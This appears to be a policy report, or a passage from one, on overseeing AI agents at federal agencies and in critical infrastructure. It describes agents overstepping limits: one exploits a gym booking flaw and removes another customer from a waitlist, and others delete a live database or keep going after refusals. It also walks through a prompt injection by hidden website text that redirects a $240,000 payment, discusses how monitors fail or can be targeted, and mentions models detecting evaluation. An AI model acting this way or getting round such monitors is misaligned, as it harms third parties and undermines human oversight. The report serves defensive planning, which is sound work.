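A refusal also has to constrain what the agent does next. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued with another approach. Auto mode limits this by returning control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

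An agency could delay a change to a group's bank account number for three days and notify the group through its old contact details. The group's treasurer would probably spot a false account number faster than any federal employee. The delay does little if nobody receives the notice or checks the change during those three days, and it makes people with urgent, legitimate requests wait.

**Making actions reversible.** *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and carrying out work in stages. The grants agent could prepare all its changes as a draft for an officer to compare with last quarter's list before anything takes effect. This works only if the system receiving the agent's requests can reverse them.

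In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning gym class. The agent exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). It also removed another customer from the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to reverse this, it said it couldn't add the customer back.

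The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal of another customer from the waiting list. It recommends having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when they may involve other people or outside services. Andrew might have rejected a prompt that read "remove another customer from the waiting list" but approved the same action if the prompt had read "cancel reservation 4412".

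Andrew also had no right to give away someone else's place, regardless of the prompt's wording, but federal employees do have the authority to approve actions that harm other people, who usually aren't there to object. Before an agency lets an agent cancel, suspend or delete anything, its staff should try to restore a test record. If they can't, the agent should only be able to prepare the request for an employee to carry out.

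## Logging, monitoring, shutdown and incident reporting

Suppose the grants agency had no approval step, and on Friday the orchestra's $240,000 went to the attacker. The next Wednesday, the orchestra's treasurer calls to ask where the money is. The grants officer finds an unfamiliar account number in the payment record, but the record doesn't show how it got there. Staff have to work out what the agent did, check whether it changed other records, stop it from doing more, and tell the right people.

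### What a log must contain

A log is a record that software writes automatically as events happen. To reconstruct an agent's action, staff need at least five kinds of information:

| What the log records | In the grants case | What staff can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The officer's request, the standing instructions and the model's version | Whether anyone asked for the change |
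| Material read | The theater's page as the harness received it, including the white text | Where the account number came from |
| Tool call | The exact call, with the old and new account numbers | What the agent tried to change |
| Identity | The agent's identifier, the officer's name and the token | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Result | The payments system's reply, with the time | Whether the change took effect |

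A well-run payments system already logs the last three. It is easier to forget to log what the agent read, but that record is essential here because the attacker may have deleted the paragraph from the theater's website by Wednesday. The harness can save each document once and then refer to it by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Saving the agent's whole context at every step would store the same page dozens of times.

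The harness should also log the calls that other systems refused. If the payments system had rejected two attempts to change records outside the task, staff would know from the log that the agent had gone wrong before it made the successful change.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can also help investigators, as it did when Anthropic investigated its test incidents. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop prioritized recording this kind of activity because ordinary security tools may miss it. But written reasoning doesn't always show what caused an action, and a vendor may give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

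Such a complete log is itself sensitive. If the Department of Veterans Affairs logs everything its agents read, the log becomes a second copy of veterans' medical files, and the department has to restrict access to it as carefully as to the original files.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence, whether an attacker is controlling it or it is just freeing up disk space. The harness should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate system, using an account that can only add entries.

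Staff can make tampering easier to detect by putting a hash of each log entry into the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A skilled intruder could recalculate every later hash, so the agency should also store the newest hash somewhere else at regular intervals.

Even an unaltered log can be false if an intruder controls the machine that writes it. The payments system should keep its own record of every call it receives so that staff can compare it with the harness's log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. To match the two logs, staff need a shared task number and synchronized clocks.

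### What OMB's logging memo requires

OMB director Russell Vought's May 2026 memorandum, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14), sets the current federal logging rules. The rules cover operational technology and systems that contractors run for an agency, but exempt national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

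Agencies must keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, perhaps from a slower archive. The previous rules required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of archived storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

The logs must show accurate times, which identity performed an operation, what it opened, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. Agencies must set up automatic alerts for these and other events.

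For an agent, that covers the identity, the tool call and most of the result. Vought discusses attackers using AI and the use of AI to analyze logs, but doesn't mention logging what an AI agent reads. The closest requirement is that logs help staff determine how an attack happened. In the grants case, that arguably means keeping the theater's page, though an agency could read the requirement as covering only network records.

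The deadlines run from August 20, when CISA released its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide that agencies must follow. Their logging plans were due on November 18, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. They then have to move up a maturity scale:

| Level | Deadline | Equipment and software with usable logs | Minimum retention | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
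| 1 | December 18, 2026 | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months | Storage only |
| 2 | February 16, 2027 | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypted in transit and regularly hashed |
| 4 | None | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Also tightly controlled access |

The scale doesn't match the memo's baseline. An agency can reach Level 3 on time with three months of searchable logs, although the baseline calls for six. It can also meet every deadline before July 2027 without regular hashing, which would help it detect altered logs. The percentages count hardware and software, so they may not include an agent that an employee builds inside an approved platform.

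Keeping logs for three months can be too short. The Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm its model's break-ins. An outside organization that kept logs for only 90 days might have had little or nothing left to examine.

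According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late or lacks important details. CISA also tells agencies to treat an AI system's summary of a log as derived data and to preserve its link to the original record. Otherwise, people investigating an agent's mistake could rely on another model's description of what happened.

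### Rules, baselines and AI monitors

Logs can record an intrusion that no one notices. In one test of a critical infrastructure organization, CISA's team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems, and the security operations center flagged none of it. Bennet (2026) reported in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that a second organization's center caught the first attempt.

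The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, though it catches only what its author thought of. For example, an alert whenever an agent changes a bank account number would have caught the theft without bothering the officer much, since few groups change banks in a quarter.

A variation is the canary, a decoy that no legitimate task uses. The agency might leave a fake password in a folder and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. An agent that searches for stray credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, might well pick it up. A canary rarely gives a false alarm, but it only works if the agent touches it.

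A behavioral baseline describes what an agent normally does, so software can flag departures from it. The grants agent might usually make 300 calls in an afternoon and correct five records. If it exported all 60, the software would flag it. CISA and its allies also suggest watching the number of tokens an agent processes, because a spike can mean someone is extracting data or running up costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. The theft from the orchestra took a single ordinary-looking call, so a baseline would probably have missed it. Baselines also need rebuilding when a vendor updates the model, since the new version may behave differently.

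An AI monitor is a second model that evaluates the agent's actions, like the one in Anthropic's auto mode. If it also receives the material the agent read, it could detect that the orchestra's account number came from a theater's website, a mismatch that is hard to express in a general rule. But an attacker can then put text aimed at the monitor in that material.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency's agents take a million actions in a month, of which ten are harmful. An AI monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. On average, that gives:

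harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend more than 400 hours a month to find nine or ten harmful actions, and they would probably stop looking closely after the first few hundred false alarms. This is the base-rate problem, in which harmless actions are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than all the harmful actions do.

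These numbers are invented but plausible. The early version of Anthropic's auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of real cases of overreach. At the same base rate, it would produce about 4,000 false alarms for eight true ones.

Monitoring fewer actions helps much more than catching all ten harmful actions, which would hardly change the workload. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions can move money, disclose records or delete something, and all ten harmful actions are among them. If the same monitor checks only those 10,000, it raises about 50 false alarms, and one alarm in six is real. An agency that has already sorted its agents' actions by risk can use that list to choose which ones to monitor.

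A second monitor can also help. Suppose it reviews all the alarms, wrongly upholding 2 percent of the original 5,000 false ones and correctly upholding 90 percent of the true ones. About 100 false alarms and eight or nine true ones would remain. This assumes that the monitors make different mistakes, but two copies of the same model might both accept an attacker's excuse.

The 95 percent figure may not hold, because an attacker who can practice against a monitor will look for harmful actions it misses, as attackers do with filters.

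### The dispute over AI monitors

Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organization that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests. CyberScoop reported that they do this because of the volume of data. A person who spent ten seconds on each action would need about 2,800 hours to read a million actions.

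CyberScoop also reports that federal guidance published that month cautions developers against relying solely on AI systems for this work. The passage it quotes differs slightly, telling developers to have both people and AI systems try to defeat their controls before using them. Other parts of the guidance support CyberScoop's reading, since they call for ordinary programmed checks alongside real-time monitoring and for people to verify key facts after an incident.

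Developers have to use AI for the first reading of the logs, but that doesn't justify leaving the rest of the monitoring to it. People can decide what the monitor looks for, check a sample of what it didn't flag, and investigate serious alarms. A federal agency can also rely more on fixed rules than a developer can, because an agent that handles grants has a much narrower job than a model learning to hack.

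An alarm needs to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to act. Adding people doesn't guarantee a good response. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but the tests continued.

### What nobody yet knows how to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that practitioners still face once an AI system is in use. It draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers.

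Monitoring can be divided into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, whether people can understand it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on people. A security operations center typically covers security and perhaps part of service consistency. At a grants agency, for example, someone outside the center would have to notice if the agent began to misread budgets from small rural groups.

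One gap they identify is logging across distributed infrastructure. The grants agency's harness might run in its own cloud account, the model at a vendor and the payments system at another department, so each would log only part of what happened. Detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system performs, and capturing feedback loops between people and AI are also difficult. Such loops could arise if officers accept the agent's corrections and later agents treat those corrections as facts.

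Identifying deceptive behavior is harder still. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. That is a reason to keep monitoring an agent after a good test result, but the agent may also change its behavior if it can tell that it is being monitored.

Practitioners also disagreed or were unsure about how often to check a system and how to balance automated and human checks. They complained that organizations share too little about incidents. The report documents these gaps but proposes no tested method for closing them. An agency can use it to find what a monitoring plan is missing, but not to judge whether the plan works.

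### The October 2026 practices and control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on October 16, 2026, gives the most detailed federal advice on responding when an agent goes wrong. Its ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to organizations that deploy such agents. A federal agency that uses a commercial agent to check grants is therefore at most a secondary audience.

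The document defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator didn't specifically forbid it. Examples include moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorization. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

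An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies therefore count an agent's action as instructed if the agent was following a prompt injection. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The theft from the orchestra is therefore a serious security incident but not a control incident.

Distinguishing prompt injections from control incidents helps staff find the cause. After a prompt injection, staff need to find the attacker's text and block it from reaching the agent's tools. After a control incident, there may be no attacker, and the developer may have to change the model's training or its harness. But the person who receives the first alarm usually can't tell which it is, so the grants agency should stop the agent first and classify the event once staff have found the hidden paragraph.

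#### Preparation and detection

Besides requiring least privilege and strict network controls, the agencies ask organizations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also ask organizations to identify where an agent could leave something that outlasts its task or communicate without permission. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents that copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model without monitoring.

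Organizations should write down how they will respond to specific scenarios and automate the enforcement of those responses. They should also agree on severity scores, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. According to the National Law Review, they should assess the risks before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and senior leaders should find those risks acceptable.

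The detection practices include monitoring the model, the harness, the machine it runs on and the network. They also include canaries and monitors that treat the model's output as a possible attack on themselves.

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that those four layers leave out accounts, tokens and access grants, through which a deployed agent does most of its work. This is a serious omission for an agency that uses a vendor's hosted agent, because the vendor holds the records of what the model did and the agency may have only logs from its sign-in service and the systems the agent changed.

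#### Response and recovery

When an incident occurs, the practices recommend automatically stopping the affected agent and pausing similar ones. Investigators should then preserve the evidence, including rejected tool calls, and check whether other agents were involved or have the same weakness. People should verify the key facts. If investigators use AI, they should check its conclusions with a model from a different family, since a related model might miss the same problems.

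Before restarting the agent, the organization should rebuild its software from trusted copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. It should also test whether the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the risks it has accepted.

Replaying an incident takes care because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the grants agency reruns its agent on the theater's page and the agent ignores the notice, that is only weak evidence that the fix works. The agency should instead send the recorded tool call to a test copy of the payments system and confirm that the new rule blocks it.

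Some of the advice applies only to developers. They should preserve the model's weights, for example, which an agency that rents a model doesn't have. They should also avoid recovery methods that train a model to repeat the harmful pattern or make the pattern harder to detect. For equivalent protection, an agency would need a contract that requires the vendor to keep evidence and share it.

In November, NIST published a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. NIST also intends to revise its general incident guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

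### How to stop an agent

Typing "stop" into a chat window only gives the model more text. The safety researcher whose agent was deleting her email tried that, and it carried on. A reliable shutdown acts on the software and accounts around the model. At the grants agency, it might involve these steps:

1. The harness stops running the model and discards any waiting tool calls, including those from sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
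2. Staff revoke the agent's tokens, refresh tokens and API keys.
3. The payments office holds every payment whose account number the agent changed.
4. Staff copy the sandbox's files and memory before the harness destroys it.
5. They search other systems for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account, an automatic task or a note that another agent might read.

Stopping an agent's process isn't enough to cut off its access, because a thief who has copied its token can go on using it. Even after the token is revoked, some systems will accept it until it expires, because they verify its signature without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. Giving tokens a five-minute lifetime keeps that period short.

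The third step is most likely to save money, although on Wednesday it comes too late for the orchestra. The fourth step conflicts with the advice to destroy each sandbox after use. The harness can handle this by keeping a copy of any environment that set off an alarm and deleting the others.

#### Keeping the service running

A full shutdown also stops useful work. Robert Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the May workshop that organizations should work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking a live service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

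If the grants agency shuts down its agent, officers can check the 60 groups themselves. This would take 30 hours at half an hour each, which is inconvenient but feasible. The Department of Veterans Affairs would have more trouble replacing AI agents at a busy contact center, especially if it had already reassigned the staff who used to do the work. CISA and its allies advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready, and a civilian agency could do the same by having staff work without the agent for a day each quarter.

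A partial shutdown is often enough. An agency might remove an agent's permission to change records but let it keep reading them, and hold its proposed changes for an officer to review. This is unsafe if an attacker may be steering the agent, because the agent could still leak what it reads.

The practices also call for a shutdown policy that covers unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that fail or that someone tampers with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an agent keeps its full powers when its monitor goes down, an intruder has a good reason to attack the monitor first. But a system that shuts down at every alarm would stop thousands of times a month in the example above. The automatic response should depend on how strong the signal is:

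| Signal | Automatic response | How the work continues |
|---|---|---|
| An AI monitor flags one ordinary correction | Hold that correction | The agent goes on with the other records |
| An agent tries to enter a bank account number from a website | Pause the task and revoke its token | An officer finishes the list |
| The agent tries a decoy password | Stop it and similar agents, and revoke their credentials | Officers work by hand |
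| The monitor stops responding | Block changes and outgoing messages | Proposed changes wait in a queue |

### What an agency must report

The main federal reporting duties aren't specific to AI agents, but they cover many of the things that can go wrong with one. FISMA defines an incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts.

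FISMA requires every agency to have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents, including notifying CISA and, as appropriate, its inspector general and law enforcement. CISA's notification guidelines have given agencies one hour to report after their security center identifies a compromise. An agency must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. OMB's definition of a major incident has included demonstrable harm to national security or public safety and breaches of personal data that affect 100,000 people or more.

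M-26-14 adds that if an agency knows or suspects that someone has compromised a federal network, it must give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request, as far as the law allows.

A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, but either can occur without the other. On a reasonable reading, some of the cases discussed so far would fall as follows:

| Event at a federal agency | Control incident? | Incident under FISMA? |
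|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a website gets an agent to redirect a payment | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| An agent finds a stray token and deletes a live database against its rules | Yes | Yes |
| An agent tries to open a record outside its task and the system refuses | Probably a near-miss | Perhaps, if the attempt violated security policy |
| An agent misreads a file and wrongly recommends ending a benefit | No, if it stayed within its task | No, unless security also failed |

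The last case could harm one person more than the other cases could, and it wouldn't trigger a report to CISA. OMB's rules for high-impact AI require monitoring and, where appropriate, a way to appeal, but the agency may still learn of the mistake only when the person complains.

The orchestra case isn't a major incident, as far as the agency knows on Wednesday. Staff would report it to the agency's security center, which would notify CISA. They would also tell the inspector general, because someone stole federal money. They should warn the theater that an attacker has broken into its website, and check the other 58 groups' records.

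Under the October practices, organizations should first meet these legal duties and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with the AI centers at NIST and the NSA. A useful report would explain what the agent did without permission and why, because an ordinary breach report might describe only the damage. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

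Agencies can also be victims of someone else's agent. According to the Mitiga executive, US State Department forms were among the outside systems that developers' agents reached during the 2026 test incidents. Under the practices, developers should notify the organizations their agents affect. An agency should make sure these notices reach its security center rather than a general inquiries inbox.

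### Attackers' agents

On November 30, 2026, CISA issued an alert about criminals and foreign governments that use AI agents to break into networks. The alert covers agentic offensive frameworks, which are toolkits such as ARTEX and PentAGI that use language models to automate parts of an attack. It doesn't set rules for agents that agencies run themselves. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), published on December 3, appears to report on the same alert.

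CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organizations. It didn't give the number of incidents or name the agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. According to CISA, the toolkits use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets.

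Much of CISA's advice is familiar. It recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching the riskiest flaws first, limiting privileges and dividing networks into segments. It advises organizations to keep central logs on a separate platform that intruders can't alter, and to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also advises them to name people with authority to contain an attack and to practice their response plans.

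Naming those people in advance matters because there is little time to respond. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, MeriTalk reported. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). He recommends removing unneeded services, plugins and long-lived credentials so there is less to defend in that hour.

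For now, attackers' agents favor speed over stealth, a weakness that defenders can use. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects these agents to touch decoys that a careful human intruder might avoid.

The same decoys and central logs also help against an agency's own agents. Staff can revoke the credentials of an agent they run, but to stop an outsider they may have to block network addresses, replace stolen passwords and find every machine the intruder reached. They also need to tell the two apart quickly. An agency's own agent can make hundreds of calls in a few minutes, much like the bursts that CISA tells security teams to investigate. Without an up-to-date registry of the agency's agents, a security center might shut down the grants program on a busy afternoon or dismiss a real intruder as another department's pilot project.

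## Agents in industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure

Stopping everything first and investigating later is a poor rule for the operational technology (OT) that runs pumps and similar equipment. When a water utility shuts down its pumps, pressure in the mains drops and dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks, so the town may have to tell residents to boil their water. The grants agency can shut down its agent more safely because officers can check the websites by hand.

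A bad command can also destroy equipment. In 2026 an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and ruined the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

Some equipment has to react faster than a language model can. On a power grid, protective devices may have to disconnect a faulty line within a tenth of a second, while a model often takes several seconds to generate a tool call. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the network connection adds delay, and a storm that damages the line may also cut the connection.

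Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades. Many use protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979 and has no built-in way to check who sent a command. An old controller may therefore carry out any correctly formed command that reaches it, even one that exceeds an agent's permissions. A utility has to check those permissions before the command reaches the controller.

Security measures can also conflict with physical safety. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could lock out an operator who is trying to stop a chemical leak.

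### From the business network to the valves

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe an industrial network. It sorts systems into levels, with business computers at the top and physical devices at the bottom. At a water plant, an agent with access to each level could do roughly the following:

| Level | Equipment | What an agent could read | What an agent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
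| 4 and 5: business network | Email, work orders, purchasing | Repair requests, manuals, exported plant data | Maintenance schedules and orders for parts |
| 3: whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Years of flow, pressure and chemical readings | Records that engineers use to plan repairs |
| 2: supervision | Operators' screens and the software behind them | Live readings and alarms | Target doses, alarm limits, pumps on or off |
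| 1: controllers | Small computers that run pumps and valves | The control program and its current values | The program, including its built-in limits |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Raw measurements | Valve positions and pump speeds, normally through Level 1 |

Access to Level 1 is especially dangerous because an agent that can rewrite a controller's program can remove the limits that would otherwise stop its mistakes. Many industrial sites also have a separate safety system that halts a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. An agent should have no way to change that system.

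Even an agent confined to the business network can cause physical damage. If it receives a forged email reporting that a pump's maintenance is done and cancels the scheduled work, the pump may fail a month later.

### The December 2025 principles

The main official advice on this subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It covers older machine learning, language models and agents, and notes that plants typically use predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

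The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but invented data. They don't specify which decisions count as safety decisions. Setting a chlorine dose surely does, but it's debatable whether postponing a pump inspection by a month does.

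CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. They recommend one-way transfer for data that goes to the business network. A plant can enforce this with a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. An attacker who takes over the agent can then steal or falsify the exported copy of the data, but can't use that link to reach the plant's equipment.

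The exported data needs protection too. Network diagrams and descriptions of how a plant operates stay useful to an attacker for years, so the agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, particularly those hosted by an outside company.

People remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also want logs to distinguish the AI's activity from that of ordinary users and machines. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

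Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The utility should decide in advance how poor the AI's output can get before it switches. The fallback works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and the document warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode their manual skills. Some operational technology (OT) devices now come with AI built in, so a utility should also ask vendors how to turn those features off and whether the device works without the internet.

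The document is voluntary and leaves most specific numbers for the utility to set. Its examples of numerical targets, such as cutting a generator's downtime by 25 percent, come from a fictional case. It reports no measurements of how much its recommendations reduce accidents.

### A change in the chlorine dose

Suppose a water plant adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine to each liter of water. After a storm, a sensor downstream shows the remaining chlorine falling from 1.2 to 0.8 milligrams per liter. An AI agent compares this drop with past storms and proposes raising the dose to 2.4 milligrams per liter.

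The agent may be right, because storms wash organic matter into rivers and that matter uses up chlorine. But dirt on the sensor could produce the same reading, in which case the extra chlorine would be unnecessary. What happens next depends on how the plant has connected the agent. (The numbers here are invented, and a real plant's engineers would set their own.)

The plant sends a copy of its readings out through a data diode to an agent with read-only access. The agent proposes a new dose to the operator, who tests a water sample by hand. If the sample confirms the low reading, the operator enters the dose at the plant's own controls. An error in the proposal can reach the pump only if the operator enters it.

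**A checked proposal.** The agent submits a single number to a small program in front of the controller. The program applies fixed rules before the operator sees the request:

- The dose must stay between 1.5 and 3.0.
- It may change by at most 0.3 in an hour and 0.6 in a day.
- Two separate sensors must agree within 0.2.
- The readings must be less than ten minutes old.

The program rejects 2.4 because the increase is too large. It would pass 2.3 to the operator if the sensor readings agreed. The daily limit keeps small steps from adding up. Without it, the agent could propose 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0 over three hours, and every step would be within the hourly limit.

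These rules would still allow a cut from 2.0 to 1.5 within a day, and too little chlorine can let germs survive. The plant would probably want stricter limits on reductions than on increases.

Under **direct control**, the agent sends commands to the controller without waiting for human approval. Suppose water takes 40 minutes to flow from the chlorine pump to the sensor, and the agent raises the dose by 0.1 every five minutes until the reading recovers. It will have added 0.8 before the sensor shows the effect of its first change. For decades, engineers have programmed conventional controllers to allow for such delays, so a language model adds risk here without an obvious benefit.

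| Design | If the sensor is dirty | If an attacker steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | A hand sample can reveal the error | The operator receives false advice |
| Checked proposal | The second sensor disagrees and the program refuses | The dose can be wrong only within the limits, and only if the operator approves |
| Direct control | The dose keeps rising until another control stops it | The attacker can choose any dose the pump can deliver |

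The checked proposal needs a path into the plant, which a data diode would block. The program at the end of that path should therefore accept only a number, and the agent should have no account on the machine that runs the program.

The plant can also physically limit the chemical dose. A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose protects the town even if an attacker controls every computer. A tank that holds only a day's supply has a similar effect.

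For most plants, an agent that only reads data and advises operators is the better choice. Changing a dose takes an operator a minute, so automating that step saves little time. The agent saves more time by comparing years of readings, which it can do outside the plant's network.

### Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI agents because many of the agents' security problems come from interactions between parts. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA to find such problems. For example, a sensor, an agent and a dosing pump could together produce a wrong dose even if an engineer had tested each one separately and found nothing wrong.

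The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes the plant must prevent, such as people getting sick or the town losing its water supply. The team then lists hazards, conditions that could lead to those losses, such as water leaving the plant with too much or too little chlorine. The team turns each hazard into a requirement. In this example, the chlorine level must stay within a safe range whenever water leaves the plant.

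Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. In the checked design, the agent sends a proposal to the program, which passes it to the operator. The operator's approval changes the controller's target, the controller runs the pump, and the sensors report the result to the operator and the agent. The diagram should also include the utility's managers, because they decide how many operators are on duty.

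The team then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories:

| Category | The agent's dose proposal |
|---|---|
| Missing when the plant needs it | The chlorine level falls, but the agent proposes nothing and the operator has stopped checking |
| Harmful when given | The agent proposes an increase because of a false reading |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The proposal arrives after the operator has already raised the dose |
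| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A temporary increase stays in place after the river clears |

Finally, the team works out how each case could happen. In the third, the operator raises the dose from 2.0 to 2.3 at 2:00. The agent is using readings from 1:55, so it proposes "raise the dose by 0.3". A colleague who has just come on shift approves this at 2:04, and the dose goes to 2.6. The checks on the readings don't stop the change, because both sensors agree and the readings are less than ten minutes old. The hourly limit doesn't stop it either if the program counts only the agent's changes.

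The problem is simple to fix once the team has found it. The agent must state both the current dose and the final dose it proposes, and the program must refuse the proposal if the current dose no longer matches the one the agent stated. The program should also count the operators' changes toward the limits.

STPA-Sec, a related version, adds attackers to the analysis. The team might ask what happens if someone falsifies both sensors' readings. This is realistic because, as Help Net Security reports, the FBI found manipulated data on operators' screens after a 2026 campaign against American controllers. An agent that reads the same data as the operator would be misled too, so the hand sample remains useful.

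The allied guidance also recommends a companion method, CAST, for investigating incidents. The guidance gives no figures on how many agent failures either method catches. STPA depends on people who know the plant well, and a small utility may need outside help to use it.

### Sector rules that already reach an agent

Operators' legal duties depend heavily on their sector.

#### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the bulk power system, which consists mainly of large power plants and high-voltage lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. NERC's security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), set strict requirements on access, changes and vulnerability checks for any system that can access the grid's protected computers, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment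 In The Power Sector* (2026). That includes AI agents, even though NERC didn't write the standards with them in mind.

The standards don't fit agents well. CIP-010 requires a utility to compare changes with a known baseline. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without changing that baseline. A utility could refuse automatic updates and retest the agent before accepting a new version.

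CIP-004 requires background checks and training for people with access. Some people have suggested rewriting it so that agents could qualify for access. A writer on Energy Central argues that NERC should never do this, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or fix its faults. The writer would keep agents out of any system that operates or monitors the bulk power system. That ban seems right for control but too broad for monitoring, since an agent with a one-way copy of the data can't trip a breaker.

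The rules are also weaker for smaller parts of the grid. NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim said a growing share of OT is outside the standards for medium- and high-impact systems, according to the American Public Power Association. Georgoulis (2026) writes in *CIP Roadmap* that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, which include some solar and wind facilities. A newer standard, CIP-003-11, adds requirements to authenticate remote users and detect malicious traffic for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026).

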